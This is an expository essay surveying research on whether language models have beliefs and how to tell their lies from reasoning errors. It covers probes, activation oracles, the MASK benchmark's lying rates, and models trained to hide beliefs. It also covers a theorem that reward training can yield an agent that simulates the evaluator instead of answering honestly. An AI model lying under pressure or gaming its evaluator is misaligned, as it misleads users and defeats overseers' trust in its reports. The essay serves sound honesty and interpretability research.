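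The probe's answer is the average of y and 1 − n. Across ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. To mislead the models, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the network still encoded the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

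However, the loss penalizes credences in a sentence and its negation that don't add up to 1. The person in the last row of the table gave 0.7 to p and 0.5 to ¬p, which only a model with impossible worlds can represent. A probe that reported these credences accurately would have a higher loss than one that reported 1 and 0. Because training minimizes this loss, contrast-consistent search can't show that a network's credences are incoherent.

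The second term assumes even more. Burns and colleagues say it can be read as the law of excluded middle, by which every sentence is either true or false. But someone who has not started dividing 2,491 may reasonably give each answer a probability of 0.5, and a world that leaves the question undecided contains neither answer. Levinstein and Herrmann note in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of their paper, that training would push a probe from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.99 and 0.01 whatever the model's actual credences were. The method can therefore find only full beliefs, at best.

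It does allow mathematical mistakes. A network that is certain that "2,491 is prime" is true, and equally certain that "2,491 is not prime" is false, satisfies both terms perfectly.

### What else satisfies the loss

Many other things satisfy it too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any feature that divides the questions into two groups. For example, a probe could assign 1 and 0 to a question's two answers if the question has an even number of letters, and 0 and 1 otherwise. It would always be consistent and confident. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the feature, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

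Researchers asked a network whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead learned to tell banana prompts from shed prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's opinion chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The network does represent what Alice thinks, but a researcher who took this for the network's own belief would be mistaken.

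Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes had similar trouble with simple facts. They used contrast-consistent search to train probes on LLaMA 30b, with sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" and their negations. The linear probes reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but were right only 53% to 56% of the time. Some of the more complex probes had learned to detect negation.

Probes trained with labels also have trouble with negation. When their training data had no negated sentences, their accuracy on negated scientific facts was worse than chance. Even when trained on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies, they were only 53% to 60% accurate.

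Adding more negations to the training data would help, but properties that coincide with truth would remain a problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that such properties can satisfy the first term of the loss as well as truth does. For instance, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, always equals 1.

They also warn that an accurate probe may not measure the network's beliefs. Suppose a man's uncle is always wrong about the stock market, so the man predicts the opposite of whatever his uncle says. The man's forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on his uncle, but they are not what his uncle believes, and his uncle buys shares based on his own beliefs. A probe trained to match the truth could likewise turn a network's mistake into a right answer. Anyone looking for mistaken beliefs about arithmetic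 should therefore train the probe on easy cases and keep numbers like 2,491 out of the training data.

Newer probes still have some of these weaknesses. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating right answers from wrong ones given by the same character, which is much the same confusion as with Alice.

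In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that could be verified in their chains of thought. Two kinds of probe had worked on models that were merely told to lie, but they did much worse on these. A language model that read the chains of thought still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appeared there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

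### Changing the activations

The story of the uncle suggests a better test, which is to change the activations the probe reads and see whether the network's behaviour changes, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2022 experiment of this kind by Kevin Meng and colleagues. The language model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but no longer did so when the researchers corrupted its activations for the tower's name. They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back, and found that a middle layer was especially important.

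They could also alter that layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect from someone who believed it was there. However, when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Researchers find the same one-way access in facts that models learn through ordinary training.

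A causal test also helps to show whether the network or the probe did the arithmetic. Suppose a probe finds a direction in the activations that seems to mean "composite". A researcher could move the activations for 2,491 away from that direction and ask the model whether 2,491 square tiles can form a rectangle at least two tiles wide. If the factoring happened only in the probe, the network would not use the direction, and the answer should stay the same. If the answer changes to "no", the network probably uses the direction. The researcher should also check that the model still represents the number as 2,491, because the change may have altered the digits instead.

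Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, combined probes with tests of this kind to check language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running set of activations that every layer reads and adds to) and on single attention heads (the "heads" of the title, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones).

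| Standard | What they found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models distinguish true sentences from false ones well |
| Use | Moving the activations along a probe's direction reliably changes what the model does |
| Coherence | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data find directions that work across subjects |

The results were particularly good for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have beliefs. The result for use matters most, because it answers the objection that a probe may find information the network ignores. It doesn't show that the direction represents truth, since moving the activations towards "commonly believed" might change the model's behaviour in much the same way. Moderate coherence is roughly what we would expect from a limited reasoner, although some of the incoherence may come from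 the probes.

### Asking a second language model

An ordinary probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer in plain English any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this statement true?". At each placeholder, the researchers take a set of activations from the other model, scale it to match the size of the oracle's own activations, and add it to them.

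Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Haiku 3.5 and three open models, using about a million examples. The oracles learned to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, to classify texts, and to guess the words just before or after those whose activations they were given. The researchers then used the oracles on versions of the models that had later learned something new.

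In one test, the models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, a model followed instructions hidden in code, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, methods that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

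An oracle makes the problem of overly powerful probes much worse, because it is a whole language model. It might recover the original text from the activations and then work out the answer itself. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, favourite sport and so on. They trained the models, but not the oracles, on biographies of these people. Then they gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about her favourite food.

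The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The text contained only a name and the oracles had never read the biographies, so the extra right answers must have come from the activations. The low scores may partly reflect how the models stored the facts. The open models answered over 80% of ordinary questions about these people correctly, but were close to chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

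This test also avoids a difficulty with asking a model directly, because nobody mentioned food to the model under study. A researcher could use the same method in the museum example by copying the activations while a model recommends a visit and asking the oracle whether the museum is open today. But it is harder to show that the oracle has recovered a conclusion than a fact. If the activations contain both premises, the oracle could draw the conclusion itself, and it is as good at that as the model it came from.

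A fair comparison would give the oracle the premises as text and ask the same question. There would be evidence that the model had already drawn the conclusion only if the activations improved the oracle's answers. The oracle would also need a way to answer "?", because Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and those oracles often guess wrongly.

### Chalmers's log of thoughts

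Chalmers argues that researchers need to identify whole propositions in a network, not just single concepts. If they find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, they don't know whether the network represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know the network's attitude to the proposition, because believing that a war has started is different from having a war as a goal. He calls the search for propositions and attitudes "propositional interpretability", and its main challenge "thought logging". A thought log would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and credences over time. During a chess game, it might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win.

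Existing methods provide only parts of this. A standard probe must be trained separately for each proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues got further in 2024 by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together these can assemble "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe for that sentence. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of separate features, can find things nobody thought to look for, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions. Chains of thought consist of sentences, but they leave out a lot and sometimes misstate a model's reasons.

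A complete log may also be impossible. Chalmers notes that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so closure under this one easy rule would make the log infinitely long. He suggests logging only currently active judgments, logging the most significant attitudes, or letting researchers search for attitudes that meet some criterion. The first option comes close to explicit belief. The last resembles a knowledge algorithm and would need a stated reasoning budget for the same reason.

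He does not settle how finely a log should distinguish one belief from another. He describes propositions as structures built from concepts, but mentions that they could instead be sets of possible worlds, and he wants to include map-like representations that have no sentence structure. The choice matters a great deal in mathematics. He gives the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 as an example. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, this is the same belief as the belief that 2,491 is composite, and a log could never show a network learning the second after the first.

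Structured propositions avoid this, but someone has to decide which differences in structure matter. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard treats rewordings as the same belief, which is reasonable for their example of the cup and the dog. But "2,491 is composite" and "2,491 tiles can form a rectangle at least two tiles wide" are also equivalent, and a network could easily accept one before working out the other.

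## Telling a lie from an error in reasoning

Suppose two language models each tell a user that 2,491 is prime. The first has found the factors and wants to mislead the user, while the second has made an arithmetic mistake. Most people would say that only the first lied. The answers are identical, so a researcher can tell the lie from the error only by finding out what each model believed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement does not have to be false. *Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers no longer think lying requires an intention to deceive. A suspect might deny a theft although he knows that everyone in the room saw him commit it. He isn't trying to convince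 anybody, but it seems natural to call his denial a lie. AI developers may still include the intention to deceive in their definitions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as knowingly making false statements that the model intends people to take as true.

This dispute matters little for mistakes in arithmetic. Someone who sincerely gives a wrong answer intends her listener to believe it, just as a liar does, and differs from the liar only in believing it herself.

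On the standard possible-worlds model, the distinction between a lie and an error in reasoning disappears, because every language model believes that 2,491 is composite. By the traditional definition of lying, a language model that answers "prime" is therefore lying, and so is a student who gets a sum wrong. The standard model can also make an attempted lie look sincere. Suppose a language model wrongly concludes that 2,491 is prime and, to mislead the user, says that it is composite. It has tried to lie and accidentally told the truth, but on the standard model it has said what it believes.

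### The same answer in three situations

Suppose a language model says that 2,491 is prime, and intends the user to believe it, in each of these situations:

- It answers at once, and nothing in its activations encodes the factors.
- It writes out the divisions by every prime from 2 to 43, gets a remainder each time, and stops. Dividing by 47 would have given the factors.
- It writes out 47 × 53 = 2,491 and then answers.

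The table shows which formal models of belief count the answer as a lie. Where a modeller has a choice, the table gives the most natural one. In the last two rows, each division counts as one step, as does the inference from the product to "composite". The budget is the number of steps allowed beyond those the language model has already taken.

| Formal model | At once | After dividing by 43 | After writing the product | What the verdict depends on |
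|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | lie | lie | lie | nothing |
| Impossible worlds | no lie | no lie | lie | which impossible worlds the modeller leaves in W′ |
| Awareness as vocabulary | lie | lie | lie | whether the language model has the concept "composite" |
| Awareness as any set of sentences | no lie | no lie | lie | whether the modeller puts "2,491 is composite" in the set |
| Fragments made of possible worlds | lie | lie | lie | nothing, however many fragments there are |
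| Budget of 1 step | no lie | no lie | lie | the size of the budget |
| Budget of 2 steps | no lie | lie | lie | the size of the budget |

If a language model did not lie, it may have made an honest mistake or it may have been guessing. Impossible-worlds models allow either explanation, but in an awareness model with at least one possible world in W′, the best defence of the language model is that it was guessing. Elga and Rayo's behavioural test for belief would also allow an honest mistake.

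With impossible worlds or an arbitrary awareness set, the evaluator has to decide what the language model has worked out before using the formal model to tell a lie from an error. A budget at least makes that decision explicit. The choice of budget can be arbitrary, but the definition of lying favors a small one because lying depends on what the speaker believes, not on what she could have found out. In Bjerring and Skipper's notation, a lie requires B φ, where φ is "2,491 is composite". The language model that stopped at 43 satisfies only ⟨2⟩B φ, meaning that it could have come to believe φ with two more steps of reasoning, so it was careless but did not lie.

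With a budget of 0, even a language model that has written out the product before answering "prime" is lying only if it has also concluded that the number isn't prime. Language models sometimes miss one-step inferences, so you can't tell from a single transcript whether it drew that conclusion, but repeated trials would help. Suppose that the language model writes the product and then says "prime" in 20 of 1,000 runs when it has no reason to mislead anyone, but in 300 of 1,000 when the user has offered a reward for a prime number. Ordinary slips would account for only about 20 of the 300. The rest look like lies, unless the offer also made the language model reason worse.

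### How MASK tests for lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a language model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a proposition whose truth is known. In a sample reproduced in Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the model plays the communications officer of a man accused of voter fraud. The model is instructed to protect his reputation by any means necessary, and a member of the public asks whether the accusation is true.

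The test works like this:

1. Ask a neutral question about the proposition three separate times.
2. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, ask two related questions as well.
3. If all the answers fit together, record them as the language model's belief. Otherwise, record that it has no belief.
4. Apply the pressure and record what the language model says.
5. Count a lie if it makes a clear statement that contradicts its recorded belief.

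A second language model reads the answers and works out what each one implies. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the final verdicts agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time. Their definition of lying includes an intention to be believed. The test doesn't check for that intention, but they tried to write situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone.

They tested 30 widely used models. These are some of the results, with the last column worked out from the other two:

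| Language model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% |

Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but lied more often. Repeating the pressure also increased the share of examples on which a model lied at least once, which reached 63.0% for GPT-4o over ten attempts.

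To check that these were lies, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure. Its reports of whether it had lied matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence when the fact is easy to recall, but it would be weaker for arithmetic, because a model that retracts its answer about 2,491 may have only just found the factors.

Honesty varies widely among later models. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK* scores models by the percentage of examples in which they don't lie. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with it and 72.3% without, but o3-mini's score fell from 49.7% at low reasoning effort to 48.9% at medium and 46.8% at high. If o3-mini's false statements had been mistakes caused by too little reasoning, more effort should have reduced them. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier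 models* tested seven newer models and found that most still fitted the trend for models trained with more computation to be less honest, but two were far more honest than the trend predicts.

Researchers can also raise the score without giving a model new information. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that shifting the activations of Llama 3.3 70B raised its score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest on facts that the model knew or that the prompt had supplied, which suggests that it had the right answers but was not using them.

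### Beliefs that are unstable or unfinished

MASK never counts a statement as a lie if the language model's answers to the neutral questions conflict. This avoids mistaking confusion for lying, but it makes the honesty score a poor way to rank models. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9% because it rarely lied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4% even though it gave honest answers more than three times as often. Scale Labs acknowledges that the score rises when a model's beliefs are unclear. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases with no belief, the link between more training computation and more lying weakened but did not disappear.

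A belief that the language model has never worked out is harder to handle, because the neutral question may lead the model to work it out. In the voter fraud sample, the model is told to think through its reasoning before it answers the neutral question, but under pressure it may answer only "yes" or "no". This difference probably matters little for a fact that the model only has to remember. But a model asked in these two ways whether 2,491 is prime might find the factors when it has room to reason and say "prime" when it doesn't, and MASK would record a lie. Asking the neutral question three times would not reveal the problem, since the model could find the factors every time.

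Ren and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by choosing well-documented facts. Anyone extending their method to mathematics or planning would have to allow the same amount of reasoning, including any hidden reasoning, in both conditions.

In some MASK examples, the prompt itself supplies the fact, and MASK skips the neutral questions. According to the replication, 274 of the 1,000 public examples are of this kind, and the test assumes that the model knows what the prompt has told it. That assumption is reasonable for a stated fact but would not be for its consequences. A model given the woman's three premises about the museum may not have concluded that the museum is closed.

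### When the prompt changes the belief

Comparing two conversations also assumes that the language model believes the same thing in both. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question this. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen contradicts what it says in other conversations but is not a lie.

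Smith and colleagues also argue that some of MASK's prompts can lead a language model to write fiction. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether the documents he guards are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions describing the agent's ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always dropped the MASK persona and said that it was Gemini.

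Measured dishonesty could depend heavily on how an evaluator treats role-play. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty as measured by MASK, then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, a newer version of the test doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. On that version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest 0.67% of the time and Grok 4.6 1.90%. Because the two versions were run on different models, these figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the new scoring.

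### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Lying is possible because listeners normally assume that speakers believe what they assert. G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that this makes some sentences absurd to assert even though they could be true, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". An arithmetical example is "2,491 is composite, but I don't believe that it is". This is true of anyone who hasn't found the factors, but the standard model implies that it is always false.

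In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether twelve language models understand Moore's paradox. The models judged whether Moore-paradoxical sentences made sense when a character called Robin said them. Like people, the models usually accepted these sentences less often than ordinary sentences and more often than contradictions. They accepted the sentences much more often when Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet instead of asserting it. The increase was 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't.

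Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin would say in various situations. In one, she has seen inspection results showing that a glass walkway is safe, but she still believes it isn't. Philosophers have proposed different rules for what she may assert:

- On a belief norm, she may assert only what she believes, so she can say that the walkway isn't safe.
- On a justification norm, she may assert only what her evidence supports, so she can say that it is safe but that she doesn't believe it.

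Most of the models had her follow the belief norm. But when Zheng and colleagues asked them who might say "it is safe, but I don't believe that it is", many of them named Robin in this same situation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't work it out from what a speaker would say. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning more than 89% of the time.

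All of these questions were about Robin, so they don't show which norm the models follow in their own assertions. The two norms are still useful for judging an answer about 2,491. A language model that calls the number prime because it looks prime satisfies the belief norm but breaks the justification norm. An evaluator can therefore criticise the model for making an unjustified claim without calling it a liar.

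### A definition of deception based on behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed definitions in 2023 that refer only to what an agent does and would do. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise them:

- An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
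- An agent intends to cause an outcome if, roughly, it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway.
- An agent deceives another about φ if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes φ, and the agent does not believe φ itself.

In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and an opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 points if there is no attack. A weak signaller also gains 1 for retreating, but retreating reveals that it is weak, so the opponent attacks. It therefore earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the opponent wrongly believes that it is strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and earn 3, which shows that it defended to prevent the attack.

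These definitions suggest a test for the language model that says 2,491 is prime. A researcher could privately tell it that the number is 47 × 53 and see whether it changes its answer to the user. A mistaken model should change its answer, but a lying model already has the information and so has no reason to. The message has to be private because a lying model might switch to the truth if it thought the user could check.

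The test doesn't require the researcher to choose a reasoning budget, but it also picks out statements that aren't lies. Suppose a language model says that a number is prime because the user wants a prime, without having checked, and would say so whatever the number's factors were. The model hasn't lied by the traditional definition, because it doesn't believe that the number is composite. It can still have deceived the user by Ward and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't believe that the number is prime either.

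Arithmetic doesn't quite fit their framework. Whether the agent believes that 2,491 is composite depends partly on what it would do if it observed that the number was prime, but it couldn't observe that in any possible world. A modeller would have to add a variable that can take the value "prime", which amounts to adding an impossible world.

### Why rewarding correct answers does not guarantee honesty

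In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge: how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including things that its developers cannot check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They describe the environment with a causal model, in which variables influence one another with certain probabilities, and they describe the agent's beliefs with a second model of the same kind. If a question asks for the value of a variable Y, the answer y is honest exactly when, for every other possible value z,

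Pr(Y = y, given what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = z, given what the agent observes)

These probabilities come from the agent's own model, so an honest answer is the agent's best guess, whereas a truthful answer is one that is true. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, his call is honest but not truthful.

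Under this definition, an answer is either honest or dishonest, even when the agent is unsure. If the agent's credence that 2,491 is composite is 0.6, then "prime" is a dishonest answer. Whether it is also a lie depends on whether 0.6 is enough for belief. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, discusses treating insincerity instead as a matter of degree when a speaker is uncertain. Friedl and colleagues accept that their definition would have to change if the question asked for a credence instead of a best guess.

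Their main theorem is easiest to see with a made-up example. Suppose an evaluator calls a number prime if 2, 3, 5 and 7 all fail to divide it, apart from those four primes themselves. She is right about every number from 2 to 120, because any composite number below 121 has a prime factor no greater than 7. Her developers train an agent on those numbers and reward it when she marks its answer correct. Two agents would get full marks:

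- One reports its own best guess.
- The other predicts what the evaluator would say.

These agents behave identically on the training numbers, so no feedback on their behaviour can favour the honest one. They behave differently on numbers such as 2,491, which the evaluator would mistake for a prime. The agent that simulates the evaluator calls 2,491 prime even if it knows the factors.

Friedl and colleagues prove this in general. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, then it may produce the simulator. If she makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, then every agent capable enough to earn the most reward in all circumstances is a simulator. In the example, this could happen if the training numbers went up to 3,000,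 because the honest answer about 2,491 would lose marks.

For the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the theorem proves only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is. Training that also uses evidence from inside the network, such as a probe's output, might favour the honest agent, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

### Honesty without perfect reasoning

Friedl and colleagues assume that all agents make optimal use of their models of the world. They mention in a footnote that one agent might be better at mathematics or have more computing power than another, but they set this aside. Their agents can therefore lack information or have a false model of the world, but they cannot fail to work something out.

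This assumption brings back logical omniscience. If an agent's model includes correct arithmetic, its only honest answer by their definition is "composite", and an agent that says "prime" because it hasn't finished dividing counts as dishonest. The natural fix is to use the probabilities the agent has reached within a stated reasoning budget. The agent with no time to divide could then honestly answer "prime" if that was its best guess.

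This repair also affects their result that, in suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Without optimal reasoning, an agent can have all the information it needs and still give a false answer honestly. Rewarding true answers still gives the agent a reason to report its best guess, but an evaluator can no longer treat a false answer from a well-informed agent as a sign of dishonesty.

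The argument that two agents can get the same marks in training still holds when computation is limited, and the limit may make the problem worse. Simulating the evaluator takes at most four divisions for any number, while finding the factors of 2,491 by trying the primes in order takes fifteen. Training that favours using less computation would therefore favour the simulator. In other cases, predicting a human evaluator might take more work than answering the question, and a limit on computation would help the honest agent.

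Limited computation also makes dishonesty harder to recognise after training. An honest agent that has run out of time and an agent that simulates the evaluator may both say that 2,491 is prime. Researchers could try giving both more time. An honest agent that tries the primes in order will change its answer when it reaches 47, while the simulator will keep saying "prime". But an honest agent that uses a bad test for primes will also keep saying "prime", so researchers would have to show it the factors as well.
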